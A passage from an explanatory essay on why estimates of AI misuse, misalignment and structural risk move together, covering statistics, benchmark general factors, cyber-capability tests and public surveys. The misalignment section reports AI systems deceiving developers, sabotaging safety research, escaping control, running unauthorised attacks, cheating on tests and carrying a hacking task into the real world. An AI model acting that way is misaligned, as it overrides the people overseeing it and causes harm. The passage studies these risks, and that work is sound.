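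A residual correlation of zero would be good evidence that belief about capability connects the estimates, but it wouldn't show which belief came first. Someone might read a frightening book about misaligned AI, come to expect very powerful systems as a result, and then raise their estimate for misuse. Their belief about capability would then be a step between their view of misalignment and their estimate for misuse. If most people reasoned this way, controlling for belief about capability would remove the correlation between the two risk estimates, just as it would if that belief were their common cause. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, make the same point about studies of diet, where the correlations are identical whether a third factor causes the other two or lies on the path between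 them. To tell the difference, researchers would need other evidence, such as a record of how people's beliefs changed over time.

Records over time can also mislead, because two quantities that both rise will be correlated even if they have no common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen for centuries, though nobody thinks they share a cause. A researcher who pooled AI forecasts from several years could wrongly infer a common cause in the same way. If estimates for misuse and for structural risk had both risen for unrelated reasons, they would be correlated in the pooled data even if they were unrelated among people surveyed on any one day.

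### When the survey measures capability belief badly

A partial correlation fully removes the effect of a common cause only if that cause is measured accurately. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more people drown in swimming pools. In a simulation of 120 summer days, ice cream sales and pool deaths correlated at 0.49. Removing the effect of the recorded temperature brought the correlation to about zero, as it should. Removing the effect of people's own ratings of how hot it felt lowered it only to 0.33. The ratings measured temperature too roughly to remove all of its effect, and what remained looked like a direct link between ice cream and drowning. This false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 runs of the simulation.

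Belief about capability is at least as hard to measure as heat. Suppose this belief is the only cause of a 0.6 correlation between estimates of misuse and misalignment risk, so that controlling for a perfect measure of it would reduce the correlation to zero. Suppose also that survey answers about capability correlate at only 0.65 with what people really believe. Each risk estimate will then correlate at about 0.77 with the belief but only about 0.50 with the survey answers. Controlling for those answers will leave a partial correlation of about 0.46 between the two risk estimates, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that belief about capability explains only a small part of the original correlation.

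A correlation of 0.65 with the real belief isn't unusually poor. It corresponds to a reliability of about 0.42, meaning that about 42% of the variation in the answers reflects real differences between people. Westfall and Yarkoni gave their heat ratings a reliability of 0.40, which they consider fairly typical of a single question in psychology.

A bigger survey doesn't solve the problem either. It can make a researcher more certain that the residual correlation isn't zero, but it doesn't correct the error in that correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false findings of this kind become more common as samples grow, and can become almost certain in studies of thousands of people.

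Better questions about the common cause help, because Zoh and colleagues showed that the false residual correlation steadily shrinks when only the measure of that cause improves. Westfall and Yarkoni's earlier results seemed to imply that a mediocre measure could be worse than a very bad one, but Zoh and colleagues traced this to an assumption that all the variables are measured equally badly.

*Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* (Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre, 2020) gives a formula for how reliable the measure of a common cause would have to be before a leftover correlation was evidence of anything else. For the earlier example, in which 0.22 remained, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.82. If the measure of capability belief were exactly that reliable, we would expect a leftover correlation of 0.22 even if that belief explained everything. In a survey of 200 people, however, the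 true leftover correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.08, which would raise the required reliability to about 0.92. Few single questions come close to this. The paper recommends measuring the cause in several ways, which here would mean asking several questions about capability and combining the answers.

These calculations assume that errors in the capability answers are unrelated to the risk estimates. If some people write down high numbers for every question, this assumption fails, and a survey could overstate the role of capability instead of understating it.

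### Looking for a single cause without measuring it

Another test avoids the problem because it doesn't require measuring capability belief. It goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that a single general intelligence influenced people's results on different mental tasks. Nobody could observe this general intelligence directly, which makes it what statisticians call a latent variable. But if it was the only thing linking the results, the correlations between them had to fit a certain pattern.

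The test needs at least four estimates. Suppose a survey splits misuse into cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also asks about misalignment and structural risk. Suppose also that these four estimates correlate with a single hidden cause at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which statisticians call their loadings. If nothing else links the estimates, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. The estimates for cyberattacks and biological weapons would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

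There are three ways to divide the four estimates into two pairs. For each way, multiply the correlations of the two pairs:

| Pairs | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks with biological weapons; misalignment with structural risk | 0.56 and 0.30 | 0.168 |
| Cyberattacks with misalignment; biological weapons with structural risk | 0.48 and 0.35 | 0.168 |
| Cyberattacks with structural risk; biological weapons with misalignment | 0.40 and 0.42 | 0.168 |

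The products must be equal because each is the four loadings multiplied together. This equality is Spearman's tetrad condition. Suppose the two misuse estimates also share another cause, such as a belief about how many people want to commit mass murder, which raises their correlation from 0.56 to 0.70. The first product becomes 0.21 and the other two stay at 0.168. A researcher would know that one hidden cause couldn't explain all the correlations, and that the extra link was probably within one of the two pairs in the first row.

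The test is much weaker with only three risks. There are three correlations and three unknown loadings, so a researcher can usually find loadings that fit perfectly, whether or not there is a single cause. An exception is when the correlations are very uneven. If misuse correlated at 0.6 with misalignment and at 0.5 with structural risk, but those two correlated at only 0.1, misuse would need a loading of about 1.7. A loading here is a correlation, which can't exceed 1, so a single cause couldn't produce this pattern. Statisticians call such results Heywood cases. A survey covering only misuse, misalignment and structural risk could therefore rule out a single cause if the correlations were uneven enough, but it could do little to confirm one.

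Even with four risks, estimates can pass the test without all sharing one cause. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, point out that the products are also equal when one hidden cause affects three of the quantities and a different one affects the fourth. For example, beliefs about capability might affect the estimates for cyberattacks, biological weapons and misalignment, while beliefs about international politics affect the estimate for structural risk. If people who expected powerful AI also tended to distrust governments, all four estimates would be correlated and would pass the test.

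Positive correlations alone are even weaker evidence. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes an old rival to Spearman's theory, in which every mental test draws on many basic processes and any two tests share some of them. This overlap makes all the scores correlate, even though general intelligence isn't the cause. Estimates of AI risk could correlate for the same reason. A person's estimate of misuse risk might depend on dozens of small beliefs about software, criminals and the police, and their estimate of structural risk might depend on dozens of beliefs that include some of the same ones.

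Above all, the tetrad test can't identify the hidden cause. If some people were simply more fearful than others, and fearfulness raised every estimate, the products would be just as equal as if the cause were a belief about capability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes mathematical results showing that a hidden common cause can always explain a correlation if there are no limits on what that cause may be. The capability argument avoids this objection because it specifies the cause and implies that each risk estimate will rise with it. Researchers can check both claims, but only by asking people about capability.

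### How far capability can move an estimate

There is also a limit on how much disagreement a belief about capability can explain. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers that go into it, so on the curves that Walter and Ruth share, an estimate must be between 1% and 20% for misuse, between 0.1% and 25% for misalignment, and between 2% and 30% for structural risk. Someone who puts misalignment at 40% must be using a different curve, however capable they expect AI to become.

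Victor's and Nora's estimates don't fit these curves. Victor puts structural risk at 1%, which is below the curve's lowest point. Each of Nora's estimates is within range, but she can't consistently hold all three. Her 20% for misuse is possible only if she is certain of high capability. She should then give 25% for misalignment and 30% for structural risk, but she gives 15% and 25%.

The limit also applies to ratios. The structural curve rises 15-fold from its lowest point to its highest, so the estimates of two people who share it can't differ by more than a factor of 15. Nora's and Victor's estimates differ by a factor of 25, so they can't share this curve.

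This doesn't prove that they disagree about more than capability, because the curves belong to Walter and Ruth. Curves that ran from Victor's figures at low capability to Nora's at high capability would fit both lists perfectly if Victor were certain of the low level and Nora of the high one. Two lists of overall estimates can always be reconciled this way, so the test requires knowing the actual curves.

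Researchers can test whether beliefs about capability explain a person's risk estimates by asking for conditional forecasts, in this case how likely each harm is if AI capability turns out to be low, middle or high. If the person's overall estimate falls outside the range of their own conditional forecasts, their reasoning is mistaken. If it falls within their own range but outside most other people's, they disagree with the others about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of capability. This range test works for a single person, whereas the tests based on correlations need a group.

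Comparing forecasts conditional on a level of AI capability works only if everyone has the same levels in mind. If the top level is "superhuman AI", one person may imagine a system slightly better than the best scientists and another may imagine something far beyond them. Their forecasts would then differ even if they agreed about how dangerous each system would be. Two people who understand a level differently might also give the same number, which could hide a disagreement about the danger.

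### The chance of at least one catastrophe

A belief about AI capability can move a person's estimates of different risks together. Capability itself can also be a common cause of the harms, which changes how a forecaster should combine separate estimates into the chance of at least one catastrophe.

Ruth's beliefs imply that the three harms aren't independent, because all of them are much more likely if capability is high. If they are independent at any given level of capability, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3% at low capability, 15% at middle and 58% at high. Weighted by her probabilities for the three levels, these average 39.7%. If she instead treated the harms as independent overall, she would multiply her chances of avoiding each one (86.4%, 84.1% and 79.4%) to get a 57.7% chance of avoiding all three, and so a 42.3% chance of at least one catastrophe.

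A common cause lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe because it concentrates the catastrophes in the same futures, leaving more futures with none. For the same reason, it raises the chance that all three happen. For Ruth that chance is 0.9%, twice what it would be if the risks were independent. For Walter it is about 0.08%, 26 times what it would be under independence, although his chance of at least one catastrophe falls only from 9.6% to 8.9%.

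The same arithmetic applies when engineers assess AI systems that work in several steps. In an example from *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026), two steps each have a 5% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 9.75%. With the example's positive correlation, that chance falls to 8.33%, but both steps are more likely to fail together, as with the two pumps of the same make. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that any positive correlation between two events has both effects.

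With three or more events, the chance of at least one can be higher than under independence even if every pair is positively correlated. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* gives an example in which the chance of at least one failure is 96%, compared with 87.5% under independence. This can't happen with Ruth and Walter's three risks, because they all rise with the same factor and are otherwise independent.

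A common cause doesn't change the average number of catastrophes. Ruth's three estimates add up to about 0.5, so many worlds like the one she describes would average one catastrophe for every two worlds, whether or not the catastrophes clustered in the same worlds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that the expected total loss likewise doesn't depend on correlation, as long as the total is the sum of the separate losses. It adds that the total could exceed that sum if disasters that a society could manage one at a time struck together and weakened its ability to respond.

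Correlation is bad when safety depends on at least one of several defences working. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together in one case in ten billion. Perfect correlation would raise that to one case in ten, and nine of the techniques would add no protection. If greater AI capability tends to defeat many defences at once, misalignment risk could rise very steeply with capability.

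## Whether capability is one quantity and every risk rises with it

The capability argument requires that AI's various abilities grow together closely enough for one belief to cover them all, and that each kind of risk becomes more likely as they grow. There is good evidence on the first claim for current AI systems, but the evidence on the second is thinner and differs from risk to risk.

### A general factor in test scores

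Developers test AI models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AI models show the same pattern more strongly. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank models, the median correlation between two rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in programming as to its rank on another mathematics test.

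Because the benchmarks agree so well, the group combines 39 of them into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the underlying scores. The first component explains about half of the variation between models, and every benchmark counts positively towards it. Other studies find a larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to one factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, puts the first component's share at 79.4% for twelve benchmarks. The results differ partly because the studies chose different models and benchmarks, and because Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. Even one half is in line with human test results, where a single component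 typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation.

The general factor may be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed four benchmarks over time. One component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began selling models that reason at length before they answer. These newer models improved more on hard reasoning problems than on tests of general knowledge. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so one component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks were unrelated. Krakauer treats the results as provisional.

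### Why the scores rise together

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Scores that all rise over time will be correlated, just as sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London are. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results for models released from 2019 to 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. The factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, and 59.6% after Zhu removed the effect of date. Because the sample had only 96 model configurations, the true drop could be anything from zero to more than 30 percentage points. On Zhu's best estimate, though, models released at about the same time still tend to be strong or weak across the benchmarks.

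The trend over time matters more to Nora and Victor than differences between models of the same age, because they disagree about how far the systems of 2040 will surpass today's. They therefore need to know whether AI's abilities will keep rising together, which depends on why those abilities have risen together so far.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

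After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a hint that a model's strengths also depend on what its developer focuses on. A second, much smaller component separated models that are good at long tasks on a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models hadn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, since the component was only borderline significant.

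Evidence on whether dangerous abilities rise with general capability is mixed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks that hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. We would expect this if capability were one quantity. But AISI also studied protein models whose developers had removed selected data before training, and found this safeguard "effective and selective", although further training might undo it. So developers can hold back one ability without holding back the rest, at least in specialised biological models.

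When a new model improves at everything at once, its developer may have improved one underlying ability or had enough money to improve many separate ones. For example, OpenAI reported that its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra led the field in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It also scored 98% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games.

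The capability argument can work in both worlds. In a deep world, Nora's belief is about a technology, but in a contingent world it is also about which abilities developers will pay to build. Abilities with few paying customers, such as designing pathogens, might fall behind the rest in a contingent world. A person could then expect superb AI programmers and lawyers in 2040 without expecting AI to help a bioterrorist much.

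### From test scores to danger

Even if one number perfectly summarised today's benchmark scores, it might not determine how dangerous future systems are, because benchmarks barely measure some of what makes a system dangerous. Suppose one copy of a model answers questions and forgets each conversation, while another runs for weeks, remembers what it has done, and holds the passwords to a company's computers. The two are equally intelligent, but only the second could quietly copy itself to another machine. On this view, failures come from properties such as persistence and autonomy, and intelligence mainly makes those failures bigger.

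Defenders of the capability argument can reply that autonomy will grow with capability, because companies give long-running tasks and passwords to systems that are good enough to use them. That is probably true on average, but companies still decide whether to give a system that access, and two people who agree about how capable AI will be can disagree about how carefully companies will decide.

A general factor also describes overall performance, while a dangerous project may fail because of one weak step. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a system has a 99% chance of completing each of nine steps but a 5% chance of completing the other. Its average is about 90%, yet it will complete the whole project only 4.6% of the time. A system with a 90% chance at every step has almost the same average and succeeds 35% of the time. If the first system's chance at its weak step improved to 90%, its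 average would rise by less than nine points, but its chance of completing the project would rise to 82%.

Current systems do have weak steps, as the International AI Safety Report found. Progress within a single field can also be uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges that Irregular rated easy, but only from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so difficulty ratings may be a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for an AI system.

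Capability has no natural unit either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The capability argument requires only that levels of capability can be ranked, and a risk curve that rises with capability will rise under any numbering that keeps their order. But how steep the curve looks depends on the numbering, so claims about its shape mean little unless they refer to recognisable levels, such as AI that can do all the work of an AI researcher.

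The argument doesn't strictly depend on capability being a single number either. Suppose the risk of misuse depends on skill at hacking, and the risk of misalignment depends on the ability to carry out plans lasting months. Nora can still have good reason to raise her estimates of both risks together if progress in one ability is evidence of progress in the other. Benchmark scores suggest that it is, though imperfect evidence. If two rankings have a correlation of 0.73, one accounts for about 53% of the variation in the other. Someone who raised both risk estimates by the same amount because of a single result in one field would be treating the connection as stronger than it is.

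### Misuse

Many people would like to do serious harm, or at least wouldn't mind doing it for money, but few have the skill. AI can supply the skill. The more it can do unaided, the less its user needs to know, and the more people could carry out a given attack.

AISI's tests show how suddenly hacking ability can change. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder tests, including a network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 23 successful runs. The conditions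 favored the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

For any one target, the risk can rise in a single step, with the attack always failing below some level of capability and always succeeding above it. That level differs between networks, so the total risk rises more gradually as AI becomes capable of attacking more of them.

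Greater capability can keep increasing the danger even after the success rate reaches 100%, because attacks get faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to break into Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. With $10,000, an attacker could have paid for about 23 such attacks using the first model or 59 using the second.

The speed of progress also affects risk, because faster progress leaves defenders less time to prepare. Nora's and Victor's estimates cover a fixed period, so higher capability at the end of it means faster progress during it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the first rate, the tasks get nearly three times as long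 in a year, and at the second, nearly six times. Two later models beat both trends. Someone who expects very capable AI by 2040 therefore has reason to rate misuse high both because of what the systems could do and because hospitals and power companies would have little time to prepare for them.

The main reason the curve might flatten or fall is that defenders can use AI too. In principle, a software company could have an AI system search a program for flaws before release. If the search found all of them, an attacker with the same system would find nothing. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers issued security fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026, and that as of September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

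But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in the same article that AI currently favours attackers. An attacker's tools get clear feedback, because a break-in either works or doesn't, while a defender often can't tell whether an action has helped. Failure also harms the defender more, since a faulty fix can shut down the systems it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each action, which slows the defence down. This argument applies to the present, and better AI might weaken it by predicting the side effects of a fix more reliably. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, because vaccinating millions of people takes months, whereas a software fix can reach millions of computers overnight.

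The amount of misuse also depends on who can get hold of capable systems. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If they do, a dangerous ability will reach criminals within months of first appearing, whatever safeguards the leading companies build.

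Those safeguards are improving. OpenAI reports that, in tests that used tricks to get round the models' rules, the share of forbidden hacking requests that got through fell from 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with GPT-6 Astra. But the newer model can also do more for the people it fails to refuse, so the risk need not fall in proportion. If a criminal had asked each model to attack a network of the kind used in the Zero Energy test, the older one would have agreed 41% of the time and then failed, while the newer one would have agreed 8.5% of the time and then succeeded. The two tests measured different things, so combining their figures is only an illustration, but it shows how a model can become better protected and more dangerous at once. For easier targets, which both models can break into, the better safeguards would reduce the risk.

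Some misuse needs little capability. In November 2026 the British agency said that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using cheap open models and tools made for testing security. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Victor could expect AI progress to stop tomorrow and still expect more of these attacks, because the necessary systems already exist and criminals are still learning to use them.

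The risk of misuse therefore starts above zero and rises with capability over the range tested so far. Its level depends on access, safeguards and the state of defences. For hacking, the risk could eventually fall as capability grows if defenders get strong systems first and can act on what they find, but there is less reason to expect this for biological weapons.

### Misalignment

The overall risk from misalignment could rise as AI systems become more capable, even though it might seem that they should be less likely to go wrong because they understand better what people want. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, gives the reasons in *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* and separates three ways in which capability matters.

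Systems that can do more reasoning in a form people can't read are more likely to end up deceiving their developers without anyone noticing. Redwood Research also expects more of these systems' ability to come from training on long tasks, which it thinks makes bad aims more likely.

Capability also affects how people use a system. People now check much of what AI produces, especially where mistakes are serious, and give it limited powers. As systems improve, companies will find it profitable to run huge numbers of them with broad powers and little checking. Finally, a system has to be very capable to do serious damage on purpose. Sabotaging safety research without being noticed is hard, escaping a company's control is harder, and taking power from humanity would require outcompeting everyone.

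These effects multiply. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of having dangerous aims, a 10% chance of getting an opportunity to act on them, and a 10% chance of succeeding. The overall risk is 0.05%. A more capable system with three times the chance at each stage would have an overall risk of 1.35%, which is 27 times as high. Misalignment risk can therefore rise very steeply with capability even if no single probability changes dramatically.

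Redwood Research's guesses also rise steeply with capability. For AI that makes AI research three times as fast, it rates the danger as equivalent to a 0.25% chance of AI taking over. The figure is about 5% for AI that makes the research ten times as fast, and 25% for AI just capable enough to automate it completely. These guesses are rough and assume that the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment.

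That assumption matters because safeguards could make the curve fall. Without safeguards, the danger rises fivefold between the last two levels. If safeguards removed none of the danger at the lower level, they would have to remove more than 80% of it at the higher level for the curve to fall. If they removed half at the lower level, they would have to remove more than 90% at the higher one. Capable AI might help by doing safety research or monitoring other systems, but then people would have to trust the systems that do this work.

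How risk rises with capability also depends on how developers build AI. Redwood Research thinks the risk of misalignment would be substantially lower if systems continued to reason in words that people can read. Two equally capable systems could differ in this respect, so someone who expects readable reasoning to last can consistently expect high capability and a fairly low risk of misalignment.

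More capable models seem to follow instructions better. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include instruction-following, and scores on every pair were positively correlated. But a model can follow instructions well and still ignore limits that nobody spelled out. When Claude Mythos 5 took its hacking exercise into the real world, it was still pursuing the task it had been given. AISI has also found that GPT-6 Astra carries out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did, and it has seen cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A single comparison between one company's models doesn't establish a trend, but it counts against the idea that misbehaviour simply disappears as systems improve.

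Researchers have also asked what kind of errors capable systems make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can come from bias, where it gives the same wrong answer every time, or from variance, where it gives a different answer each time. Failures from bias look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, while those from variance look more like industrial accidents. *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", and reports that in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. If that held generally, it might suggest that future AI will fail erratically rather than by scheming.

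*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes this finding. It argues that the technical measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence, and that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the relationship between size and coherence is complex and that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets.

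Even a clear result on incoherence would not show how risk changes with capability, because incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.04 and 0.06, incoherence rises from 25% to 60% even though both kinds of error shrink. Risk also depends on the consequences of errors. A large model might pursue a wrong goal less often than a small one and still be more dangerous, because it has more power when it does.

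Misalignment risk is probably close to zero at low capability and rises steeply once systems can act alone and get round human control. It must level off eventually, because once a system would be certain to succeed if it tried to take power, more capability can't raise its chance of success. The remaining risk then depends on the system's goals and what people allow it to do. Of the three risks, misalignment depends most on high capability.

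### Structural risk

More capable AI can raise structural risk by making human work less necessary. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need staff, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. Each company or government that replaces workers with AI may be making a sensible decision, but together they could leave most people with little bargaining power.

This mechanism needs capable AI, because a system that does half of a job badly doesn't replace the person who holds it. Zhu's study gives some support for linking the mechanism to general capability. Four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or similar tasks, and these four didn't form a separate factor. A single general index built from the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on these four. Using several factors raised this to about 81%, but the single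 index did better under another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. So models that are better in general are mostly better at simulated work too. Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance in real jobs.

AI that can do a job replaces workers only once organisations adopt it. A bank may take years to rebuild its procedures around AI, and a law may require a person to sign the documents. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that society adapts slowly can expect highly capable systems by 2040 and still expect most people to be working. Once AI has replaced nearly all human labour, more capability can't replace much more of it, so the curve levels off.

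Greater capability also gives rivals more reason to race. A company or state can accept coming second when the best AI system brings its owner a small advantage, but may find it intolerable when the system brings decisive military or economic power. Every competitor then has a reason to skip tests that would slow it down. Governments already treat AI capability as a matter of national security. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that leading AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years, and Martin notes that China's top intelligence official has expressed similar concerns.

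Rivals race in response to the capability they believe in, whether or not they are right. Two governments that wrongly think an AI system that would give a decisive advantage is a year away will race as hard as two that are right to think so. The risk also depends on how far apart the competitors are, whether they trust each other, and whether they can verify an agreement. Capable AI could reduce this risk, for example by making it easier to check what a rival is doing without exposing its secrets. The risk from racing could therefore fall at high levels of capability, but only if the competitors reach that point without a disaster and want an agreement once they do.

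Other structural harms need only weak AI that many people use. A mediocre chatbot can take up evenings that a lonely person might have spent with friends. Publishers can fill their websites with cheap machine-written text because they fear losing readers to competitors that already use it, until people struggle to find anything reliable. The systems needed for this have existed for years, and the amount of harm depends mainly on how many people use them and what companies earn from that use. Better AI might sometimes reduce the harm, since a more accurate system would put fewer errors on the internet.

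Harms like these usually build up slowly, and many fall well short of the catastrophes that Nora and Victor were estimating. Still, someone who thinks they could add up to a catastrophe has a reason to rate structural risk high even if they expect only modest AI tools. The structural curve would then start higher than the misalignment curve and rise by a smaller factor. If people's estimates follow their beliefs about capability, a survey should find that those beliefs make a bigger proportional difference to estimates of misalignment risk than to estimates of structural risk.

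## How far estimates move together and how much capability explains

Researchers can test whether people bundle AI risks by asking the same people about several of them. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 118 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 396 registered voters in the United States (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). Participants estimated the likelihood, from 0% to 100%, of each of 18 harms from advanced AI in the next decade or two, and rated how much damage each would do. The harms included misuse, such as a terrorist attack with a biological or chemical weapon; structural risks, such as a war between the United States and China caused by an AI arms race; and misalignment, such as an AI system taking over from the world's governments.

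The researchers treated risks as a cluster if their ratings correlated above 0.5. In both groups, the likelihood ratings formed clusters for misuse, damage to public information, and catastrophes such as extinction. The risks within each cluster are similar. For example, someone who expects terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon will naturally expect them to use it for attack drones too.

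Correlations between different kinds of risk matter more for Nora and Victor, and these differed between voters and experts. Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think geopolitical harms likely, and those who expected geopolitical harms tended to expect catastrophes. Few such correlations reached 0.5 among experts, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts see these likelihoods as more independent.

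This counts slightly against the capability argument. If bundling came mainly from reasoning about what AI will be able to do, people who build AI should bundle at least as much as voters. They may bundle less because they know more about each risk and so have more separate reasons for each estimate. They may also agree more about capability than voters do, in which case it would cause less disagreement in their risk estimates. The cutoff also hides moderate bundling, since a correlation of 0.4 would fall below it. With only 118 experts, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true one from about 0.35 to 0.62.

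The survey had no question about how capable participants expected AI to become, so it can't show why their ratings moved together. Participants read that "advanced AI" meant systems much more capable than current ones. Those who assumed such systems would arrive had less room to disagree about capability, though people could still disagree about whether the systems would arrive within a decade or two. The researchers have published the anonymised answers, and 18 risks are more than enough for Spearman's tetrad test, so someone could check, without a new survey, whether a single hidden cause fits the ratings.

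### Worries among the public

For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Americans rated how concerned they were about eight possible results of AI development, including the loss of their own jobs. The eight ratings had an alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently a set of answers moves together. For *k* answers whose average correlation is *r*, it is roughly:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

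An alpha of 0.87 across eight answers implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two. The answers move together substantially, but one concern accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in another. People were also rating their concern, which mixes how likely they think a harm is with how bad it would be for them.

Beliefs about capability can't fully explain why the public's worries go together. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding and drunk driving. Expecting AI to be powerful wouldn't explain this greater concern about driving.

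The public's worries about AI don't form a single group either. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that move together, placed existential and immediate risks on different factors. Factors can be correlated, so the two kinds of worry may still rise together, but the result is evidence against a single cause behind every worry.

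The experiments also provide rare evidence on how one risk estimate changes when another is pushed. In the first study, existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's potential to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings for immediate harm by 0.18. Both increases would follow from the capability argument if the headlines made AI seem more powerful in general. But in the third study the effect on immediate harm was only 0.12, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons. On a ten-point scale there was no clear effect. A weak effect is compatible with the capability argument, because today's systems can already cause most immediate harms. The existential headlines didn't reliably reduce worry about immediate harm, so the two kinds of concern don't seem to compete for attention.

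### Tools, agents and experts

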